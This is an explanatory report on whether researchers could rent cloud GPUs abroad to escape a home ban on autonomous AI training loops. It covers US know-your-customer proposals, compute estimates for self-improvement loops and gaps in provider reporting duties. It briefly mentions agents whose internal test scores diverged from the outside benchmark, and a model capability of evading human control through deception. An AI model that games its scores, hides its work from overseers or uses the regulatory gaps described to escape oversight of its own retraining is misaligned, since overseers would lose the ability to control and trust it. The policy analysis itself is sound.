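# Offshore cloud rental and know-your-customer rules for autonomous AI training loops

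## Why would researchers rent computing power abroad to train AI?

Offshore cloud rental means renting someone else's computers in another country and using them over the internet. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent because training a model takes many specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive and take time to install. Some rent abroad because a foreign provider is cheaper or has chips available. Others do so because laws at home block their access to the chips or might one day prohibit their work.

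Several American politicians now want to forbid AI systems from training their own successors without human direction. If one country adopted such a rule, its researchers might continue the work on computers rented in another. Whether they could would depend partly on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to establish who its customer is and who ultimately owns or controls that customer. The person who does is called the beneficial owner. Banks have long run similar checks to prevent money laundering.

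Two US measures bring such checks to cloud computing, though their drafters had other people in mind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, mainly to defend against foreign cyber attackers (the 2024 proposal). In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies (the 2026 remote-access rule).

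### The renting chain

Up to three businesses can stand between a GPU and the person who uses it. The data center's owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud provider installs servers there and sells access to them by the hour or month. The largest providers also own their data centers. Some of the capacity goes to resellers, which rent it from a cloud provider and rent it out to others. The customer opens an account, chooses a number of chips, uploads code and data, starts the job and downloads the result. For AI training, the result is a file of weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The industry calls this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means that customers run their choice of software on rented servers, storage and networking.

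A customer can rent chips abroad without moving them, using an internet connection and a means of payment, from any country whose residents the provider is willing to serve. Lawyers call this "remote access". The 2026 rule doesn't define the term, but *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, explains it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware, software or technology itself. Rental was largely outside export control for years because, according to the briefing, BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export regulations. BIS (2026) said it introduced the new rule because the growth of cloud computing increasingly let customers reach advanced American computing power through data centers in third countries.

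A cloud provider that sells through a reseller may have the reseller's name and bank details but know nothing about the person whose code is running. The customer may also be working for somebody else. BIS evidently expects both situations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the 2026 rule covers access through an intermediary, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that it covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a Chinese company. In all these arrangements, a KYC check can show a provider who is paying and who is behind the payer, but not what the software does.

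### Two ways to count computing power

AI rules often apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of computing at which a legal duty begins. Legislators and regulators measure that amount in two different units.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP) to measure the power of the chips. TPP is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, citing a calculation by the news site TechCrunch. Each chip therefore has about 16,000 TPP, or 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

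TPP measures how fast chips can compute, while FLOP counts the operations a training run performs. At their theoretical peak, 750 such chips would take about eleven weeks to perform 10^25 operations, a threshold in one of the bills before Congress. In practice they would take longer, because chips seldom run at their peak. A TPP threshold applies from the first day, however little the customer uses the chips, while a FLOP threshold applies only to runs that perform enough operations.

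### What makes a training loop autonomous

In an autonomous training loop, an AI system proposes, runs and evaluates training experiments, and builds on the results, without a person deciding each step.

Suppose a laboratory wants a model that writes better software. It gives an existing model access to some GPUs, a budget and a score to raise, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems a model solves. The existing model then runs experiments without a person choosing them. It proposes a change to the training data, trains a small test model with that change and scores it. It keeps the change if the score rises, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. After a few hundred rounds, it combines the changes that worked to train a larger successor model, which takes over the job of proposing experiments.

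In ordinary training, a researcher reads the results and decides what to try next, even if an AI system writes all the code. Some laboratories already work in close to this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Scientific American. A high share of machine-written code does not make a training loop autonomous. The chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether a person or a model ordered the run, so the law would have to distinguish the two by who makes the decisions.

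The public debate mostly uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote that it had not reached that point. An autonomous training loop is less ambitious. It can fail to improve anything, or improve a small model at one narrow task, and still be autonomous in the sense used here. How much computing a loop needs to achieve something significant is a separate question.

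### No country appears to have a ban in force

As of December 2026, no country appears to have a home ban, meaning a national rule that forbids the autonomous training of successor models. This is most certain for US federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November. It is less certain elsewhere, because a narrow provision in a state statute, in European or Chinese law, or in a draft treaty would get far less coverage than a bill in Congress.

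The closest American proposal is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, was preparing in September 2026. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A month later Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, added a ban on recursive self-improvement to his platform, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

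Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The House and Senate versions both went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The House version generally defines advanced systems as those whose training took at least 10^25 operations.

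This pause would only partly overlap with a domestic ban. The pause would stop a very large training run that people direct at every step, and a loop that fine-tunes a model above the threshold. It would not cover a loop that trains small models from scratch, unless officials decided that the loop fell under a further provision on systems that could help create superintelligence.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain also has a bill against superintelligent AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's practice of admitting independent evaluators. Such steps provide oversight but leave autonomous training lawful. Anthropic has also suggested a "global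 coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control, but Scientific American found that the company offered few specifics.

### Why the question comes up now

Renting computers abroad to get around a ban at home is hypothetical, but people ask about it because proposals to slow automated AI development became mainstream during 2026. Some of these proposals come from the industry. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. After a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. A compulsory wait would act much like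 a short domestic ban on using one model, and it would raise the same question of whether a company could get around it by renting computers abroad.

Amodei opposes a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Casar answered that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

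Sanders intends to revive his bill when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Any such bill would still need either the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A federal ban at home looks unlikely in the near term, though more likely than it did a year ago.

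A national ban can fail because it does not bind foreign rivals, which is Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. It can also fail if people it does bind rent computing power abroad and continue their work there. Sanders and Casar's bill has provisions for both problems. It would penalize attempts to circumvent its prohibitions, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence in other countries. Neither provision specifies what the operator of a data center abroad must ask a customer who wants to rent a few hundred chips.

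### Three cases

Much depends on who rents, and from where. Three cases cover the main possibilities.

If a US home ban were in force, an employee of an American laboratory could stay in California and rent GPUs from a provider in Malaysia. American police and courts could reach the employee, but the chips, the provider and its records would all be in Malaysia. The two US measures are designed to identify foreign customers, and this customer is American. The employee might be acting for the laboratory or alone. Someone acting alone would have less money and might not be able to take the laboratory's best model. Anthropic, for example, has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News.

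A Chinese company might rent computing power from a data center in Southeast Asia that is full of American chips. BIS wrote the 2026 rule for this situation. Katten describes the rule's main aim as stopping companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. A company falls into this group if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another destination under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The company's obstacle is American law on chips, and it may face no ban at home. The rule applies whether a person or a model directs the training. This case is a useful comparison because it shows how the checks work on the customers they were meant to find.

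A researcher could move from a country with a ban to one without and rent from a provider there. In a KYC check, the researcher could give their real identity, a local address and a local bank account, and answer every question truthfully. The home country could no longer rely on its authority over its own territory and would have to claim authority over its citizens abroad, which states do only for some offenses. Moving is also the hardest of the three options for the researcher, who must give up a job and get a visa before renting the first GPU.

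## How much computing does an autonomous training loop need?

A renter might need one GPU for an afternoon or ten thousand for a month, depending on what the loop changes. Some agents edit training code and test their edits on tiny models. Others fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, or rewrite the software around a model without changing its weights. A loop would need the most computing to pretrain a successor, that is, to train a new model from random weights on a very large body of text.

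Most of the FLOP counts below are estimates based on the number of chips and hours. They assume an H100 performs about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in an hour of training, roughly 40 percent of its peak with 16-bit numbers. A chip that is idle between jobs performs fewer operations per hour.

### Editing training code

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, presented in March 2026. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the agent gets one code file it may change, one score to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives that time as five minutes and describes loops of this size as running on a single GPU. Karpathy wrote the instructions, including what the agent must not change and when it should stop, and let it work on a small language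 model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped.

Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11 percent, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Two days of continuous work would use about 7 × 10^19 FLOP on one H100, or about 6 × 10^20 on a server with eight of them. The agent chose the experiments without help, but the model it tuned was far smaller than the one it ran on, so Autoresearch was an autonomous training loop that produced no successor to its own agent.

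Other groups have built similar systems. In *AlphaLab* (2026), an agent wrote all the training code for models with fewer than 100 million parameters (weights). After a 12-layer model beat a 16-layer one, the agent tried ten layers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved three public training recipes without human intervention during the search, partly by applying known techniques. Longer searches can still use little compute. The agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) kept finding improvements on a single-GPU benchmark in runs of about a week, which would take at most 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP on one H100.

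Google, Microsoft and others spent years on AutoML, which automatically searches for good model designs and settings, usually by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML. According to Kahn, he replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

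### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else has already paid to pretrain, and many such models are free to download. In SEAL, an early version of autonomous fine-tuning by Adam Zweiger and colleagues (June 2025), a model writes its own training data and then trains on it (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). In most of the 2026 systems, a separate, more capable agent finds or generates data, launches the training, examines the mistakes and tries again.

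An autonomous training loop can run on modest hardware. The agents in *RSI-Master* (2026) had 12 hours for each research run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one H100 and a 35-billion-parameter model on eight H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Either setup could perform at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in that time.

Results at this scale are mixed. One agent in *EvoMaster* (2026) had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Its first attempt scored zero. After the agent changed the format of the training examples and the rule for choosing among saved versions, its final model got 30 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models within a fixed time, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 39.0 for its team of specialized agents. The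 general-purpose coding agent Claude Code scored 31.7 with the same underlying model, so how the agents were organized mattered as well as the model.

In the largest published example, Shi and colleagues at Amazon let agents fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on clusters of H200 chips over several weeks. People first prepared a working setup of code, data and tests. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from that setup. One reran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. A separate agent summarized the results, and another rewrote the search plan for the next round. Nobody intervened between the setup and the final submission to a public competition. The model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

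If each of the eight agents had used one server with eight H200s for four weeks, the work would have taken 64 GPUs and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is an illustrative estimate, not a reported figure. Amazon's team also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without any training. Given those weights and its graded answers to practice math problems, the model wrote code to change some of the weights, tested the edited version and decided whether to keep it. The software blocked gradients, the calculations ordinary training uses to adjust each weight. The best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, and the edited model ran out of space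 less often before finishing an answer. Each of the most successful sessions took a few hours on one GPU, so it used less than about 10^19 FLOP.

This is weak evidence of a loop that builds on itself. Five of the eight sessions ended without an edit, and only two produced a statistically significant gain. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by late November. The method still matters for a home ban, because a law that forbids autonomous "training" might not cover it.

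### Rewriting the scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own scaffolding. In each iteration, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, which read the records of its failed tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then took a programming test and was added to an archive of versions if it could still edit code. After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the share of problems solved on the test SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, and the researchers left retraining it to future work because it would take so much computing.

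*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a run of this kind costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on a second programming test. Among newer systems, one run in *Evo-Harness* (2026) takes two to eight hours. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) reports that AIDE², by the company Weco, worked unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements.

People who run such a system don't need to rent GPUs, because they can pay a model's developer for each query and the model runs on the developer's chips. Spending all of the $13,000 on H100s at $3 an hour would buy about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The system probably used much less computing than that, because the price of a query also covers the developer's other costs and profit, and answering queries uses chips less efficiently than training does.

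These loops don't train a model, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous training loop used here. They can still produce a better agent or better code for such a loop. In Google's AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects among them. Shi and colleagues note that it found a faster algorithm for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI training.

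### Pretraining a successor

Pretraining has become very cheap for models that were advanced in 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2 that year on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's test score in 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s, for about $73, according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. His run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $3 per GPU-hour. But a model of GPT-2's quality could not run a research program, so it would not be a successor to the agents described above.

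For larger models, researchers use a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in 20 days, for about $1.4 million at Karpathy's price. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten thousand H100s four weeks and cost about $20 million. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, generally takes more FLOP than that.

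No published loop appears to have pretrained a frontier model from start to finish, but laboratories describe AI systems doing parts of the work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped fine-tune a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the release's 81-page safety document does not mention this contribution.

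### Why loops start and stop

Many loops use GPUs in bursts because the agent needs the result of one experiment before it can design the next. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a cycle of thinking, training and reflecting. Training takes more than 90 percent of the time, and during it the agent makes no calls to its language model while a simple program checks that the job is still running. When the job ends, the GPU can sit idle while the agent reads the results and writes new code.

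Failed jobs and abandoned experiments break up the work further. *AutoResearch-RL* stops unpromising experiments early. When a job in *AlphaLab* runs out of memory, an agent reads the error log, changes the code and resubmits it. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent found that a system directory was missing. The same project included training jobs of about seven GPU-hours and a nine-hour test on three A100s, an older Nvidia chip, spread over six days.

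Longer pauses are possible because training software saves checkpoints, which are files containing the model's current weights and whatever else the software needs to resume from the same point later. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), each evaluated checkpoint becomes the starting point for the next iteration, which also receives a record of confirmed and failed ideas. Amazon's system starts every round from the original setup and carries over only the search plan and a log of findings. Such loops lose little if they stop for a few days.

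Not every small loop has long gaps. Seven hundred five-minute experiments would fill more than two days on a single GPU, so Karpathy's hardware can hardly have been idle. Large pretraining runs also save checkpoints, but thousands of chips work on the same job, so every hour of waiting is expensive.

### Do small-scale gains carry over?

An autonomous training loop on a few GPUs could speed up frontier development if discoveries from small experiments also improve large models. Otherwise, it would mostly produce better small models. Researchers disagree about whether such discoveries carry over to large models, partly because they are talking about different kinds of improvement.

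Karpathy expects gains found on small models to carry over to larger ones. He wants agents to tune small models together and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with people contributing only at the edges. His result supports the first step, since changes found on a 12-layer model also sped up a 24-layer model. But the larger model was still tiny. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 250,000 times the size of his January GPT-2 run, and the experiment did not test how many of the 20 changes would still help at that scale.

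The evidence is firmer for scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from their two-week run with other underlying models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffolding solved 59.5 percent of the test problems, compared with 19 percent for the original. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the rise was smaller, from 23 to 33 percent. Code that helps one model can thus help a newer one without retraining.

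Other results suggest that some gains appear only in larger models. Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of one model family the same task and tools. The model with 2 billion parameters made no edit to its weights, those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves, and only the 27-billion version improved. Tests on just the three smaller models would have suggested that the method didn't work. Yet the successful experiment needed only one GPU, so an ability that depends on model size does not always require the user to have a lot of computing power.

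Tests that need little computing can also mislead. Agents in Amazon's system found changes that raised their internal test score to a record 0.93 to 0.94, while the score in the outside competition stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system detected the mismatch and began to look for changes that raised the competition score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues add that researchers can repeat a five-minute experiment many times to average out chance variation, whereas at 30 billion parameters every repetition is another full training run. An agent that succeeds by trying everything on a small model cannot work the same way on a large one.

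Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for queries and rented GPUs. They used hundreds of GPU-hours and did all the engineering without help, although people fixed a fault in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had discarded their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial data. In one project, a later, larger test overturned the paper's main claim.

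The agents would probably have failed even with more chips. Both finished with more than half of their query budget unspent, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them already considered runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. Their study is weaker evidence about tasks with a clear score, where a loop like autoresearch can improve a model without a good sense of which questions are worth asking.

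The laboratories' own figures suggest rapid progress on such tasks. OpenAI's index of self-improvement skills covers work such as debugging research systems, tuning training recipes and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on it, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Huxiu cautions that OpenAI has not published the full tasks or the formula, so the score is not a pass rate or a measure of how close the company is to full automation. Huxiu also finds no public evidence that a system that has improved itself gets better at making the next improvement.

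On this evidence, small loops can find gains in efficiency, but nobody has publicly shown how well those gains hold as models approach frontier scale. A successor to a frontier model would still need a large pretraining run, or at least access to a large model that somebody else has pretrained. But the small loop and the large run can be separate projects. Karpathy's agent produced 20 changes to a short program, and a laboratory could copy those changes into a training run that people direct. A ban on autonomous training might then apply to the small loop but not to the large run.

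### Computing budgets by type of loop

The figures below are orders of magnitude. Those for Amazon's system and for the larger pretraining runs rest on the illustrative assumptions above.

| Loop class | Typical FLOP | Number of GPUs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing training code, with tests on small models | 10^20 to 10^21 | 1 to 8 | 2 days to a week |
| Fine-tuning a model with 4 to 35 billion parameters | about 2 × 10^19 | 1 to 8 | 12 hours |
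| Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model in several rounds | 10^22 to 10^23 | dozens | several weeks |
| A model editing its own weights without training | under 10^19 | 1 | a few hours |
| Rewriting scaffolding | no training; under 6 × 10^21 for queries | none rented | 2 hours to 2 weeks |
| Pretraining a model of GPT-2's quality | 4 × 10^19 | 8 | 3 hours |
| Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model | 7 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 20 days |
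| Pretraining a frontier successor (no published case) | 10^25 or more | 10,000 or more | 4 weeks or more |

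## What did the 2024 US proposal ask of cloud providers?

The 2024 proposal would require American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, even one who rents a single GPU for an afternoon, and to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trains a large AI model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal on January 29, 2024. No final rule appears to have followed, so providers have never had to comply with it.

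### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), describes foreign hackers who rent American servers for their attacks and move to other servers before investigators can obtain the records. Foreign resellers make this easier. The order rests mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents broad control over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, in this case one over cyber attacks that dates from April 2015. Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities.

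The Commerce Department took three years to propose the rule. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, which is a request for comments before an agency drafts a rule, and received 21 replies. It still had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023.

Biden's order extended the plan to foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would also have to verify their customers. The order (Federal Register, 2023) lets the department use emergency powers for this purpose. It also called for reports when a foreign person trains a large AI model that might have capabilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". In a message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden presented both additions as responses to the same cyber emergency.

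The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two sets of instructions in one draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In the BIS press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". The draft's requirements are the same whether a person or an AI system directs the training.

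### Identifying the customer

Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of KYC procedures suited to its size, products and risks. Suppose a French company asks an American provider for 64 GPUs. The French company's founder owns 60 percent of the shares, an investor 30 percent and an employee 10 percent.

The provider would begin by finding out whether the company and its beneficial owners are US persons. BIS defines these as American citizens, lawful permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. The French company is none of these, so the provider would have to collect the following before opening the account:

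- the company's name, address and country of incorporation, and the places from which it will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the names of the beneficial owners, and the same kinds of details about any who are foreign

The provider would also record the IP address, date and time of each log-in while the account was open. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but the department left them out because it considered them too burdensome to verify and unnecessary for establishing identity.

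A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check the founder and the investor, and would check the employee only if they had substantial control. In a company with five equal shareholders, nobody owns 25 percent, so who gets checked would depend entirely on the meaning of "substantial control". BIS did not define that phrase and asked for comments on it.

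The provider could verify identities with documents, other methods or both, and would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its customer identification program would also have to state when, after a failed check, the provider should refuse an account, when the customer could use one with restrictions or extra monitoring, and when the provider should close it.

BIS would require providers to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. A training loop that stops for a month would therefore leave no gap in the identity records. An investigator could find out who rented the 64 GPUs, who owned the company and when somebody logged in, but not what the GPUs computed.

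Every year, the provider would certify that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and threats. It would report how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify and what it planned to do about them. It would also describe the tools it used to detect cyber attacks and large training runs. A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

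Providers could apply for an exemption from the customer identification requirements if they had a good program for detecting and preventing abuse of their services. The Commerce Department would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared information with other companies. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

### Checks by foreign resellers

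Companies outside the United States would do much of the identity checking. Under the BIS proposal, an American provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written customer identification program that met the same standards. The provider would certify these programs each year and give the Commerce Department a copy of any program within ten days of a request.

The provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller was not running a CIP or was making no good-faith effort to prevent cyber abuse. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. A reseller that repeatedly failed to report large training runs would lose its service until it gave adequate assurances.

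A provider's duty to close an account begins when it receives evidence, and the draft does not require providers to audit their resellers. A reseller with a good written program and careless staff could therefore keep operating for some time. The department could request an audit of an American provider's CIP procedures. The draft does not require regular audits, but the department asked for comments on whether it should.

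The identity check would also cover only the party that signs the contract and that party's owners. If a consulting firm rents GPUs for a client, the provider would identify the firm but not the client. The training reports would cover more people, because they include transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, but the provider could report the client only if it knew the client existed.

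### Reporting large training runs

BIS defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and five-minute experiments on tiny models. It probably also includes Fan and colleagues' experiment in which a model edited its own weights, because the model used graded answers to choose the edits. A domestic ban with the same definition would avoid some disputes about what counts as training.

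Loops that rewrite scaffolding fit the proposal less well because the underlying model is not trained. Customers who only query another company's model would probably avoid the identity check too, because the proposal applies only to IaaS and a query-only service does not let them run their own software.

Providers would have to report training only for a large model whose capabilities could help someone carry out cyber attacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or writing disinformation. The definition builds on the term "dual-use foundation model", which means a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many uses, that performs well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. One of the listed dangers is evading human control through deception. This is close to the concerns behind a domestic ban, but the definition covers a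 model's capabilities rather than how it was trained, so a loop could train a harmless model without human direction and fall outside it.

The BIS text contains no compute threshold. It leaves the "technical conditions" to the Secretary of Commerce, who would publish and update them separately. Until then, section 4.2(c)(iii) of Order 14110 supplied an interim condition. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. By the earlier estimate, Amazon's weeks-long fine-tuning loop used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, so a provider would not have had to report it.

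A different condition could cover much smaller jobs. BIS suggested that the Secretary might count the computing used to pretrain a model. If that included the original developer's computing, a customer who fine-tuned a very large downloaded model on a few dozen GPUs might trigger a report. The provider would still have to find out which model the customer had uploaded. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that without narrow technical limits, the definition could include any sufficiently large model.

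The duty to report depends on what the provider knows. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a provider consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts. In one of the BIS examples, a company agrees to train a model that falls below the technical conditions, but changes during training give it reason to believe the model will meet them. The duty to report begins at that point. An autonomous loop that moved from small experiments to a large pretraining run could create the same situation, although a company that only rents out the servers would see less of the change.

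The proposal is less clear about how closely providers would have to monitor customers' work. Its definition of knowledge does not require them to inspect that work, but they would have to describe their detection tools in the annual certification. Morrison Foerster read the reporting duty as imposing significant monitoring obligations.

A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. Foreign resellers would have 15 days to report to their American provider, which would have to file with the department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. A reseller that learned of a training run 40 days after the transaction could still report to the provider on time, but the provider's deadline would already have passed.

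The provider's report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. BIS could then ask for more information. The proposal would not require the provider to ask how much of the work an AI system directs, or to wait for permission before training begins.

Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could use "special measures" to restrict or forbid accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a particular country. These measures require evidence of malicious cyber activity, defined as unlawful attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Autonomous training alone does not meet that definition. The department could also recommend steps to reduce the risk of foreigners training a model of the listed kind, but a small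 training loop would not produce one.

### Customers and providers outside the proposal

The duties depend on the nationality of both the customer and the provider, not on the origin of the chips. A foreign branch of an American company is legally part of that company, so BIS treats it as a US provider. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate foreign company, and the department said it would not count as a US provider. Two American-owned data centers in Malaysia could therefore have different duties.

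| Who rents out the computers | American customer with only American beneficial owners | Foreign customer |
|---|---|---|
| US company, including its foreign branches | provider confirms US status, then no further duties | identity check, and a report if the model is large enough |
| Foreign company reselling a US provider's service | reseller confirms US status, then no further duties | reseller checks identity and reports through the US provider |
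| Foreign subsidiary of a US company, selling its own capacity | outside | outside |
| Foreign company selling its own capacity abroad | outside | outside |

Almost none of the proposed duties would apply if an American employee living in California rented from a Malaysian provider. If the provider owned its servers, the proposal would not cover it at all. If it resold an American service, it would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that the employee was a US person, and would then have no other duties. The provider would not have to report even a training run of 10^26 operations unless the employee was acting for a foreign person.

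The employee's nationality would not matter, because anyone located in the United States is a US person. If the laboratory itself opened the account and had a foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have to verify that owner. The department also asked whether it should require secure deletion of data on accounts that only US persons own and use. Deletion would protect customers' privacy but remove the records investigators would need to enforce an American home ban.

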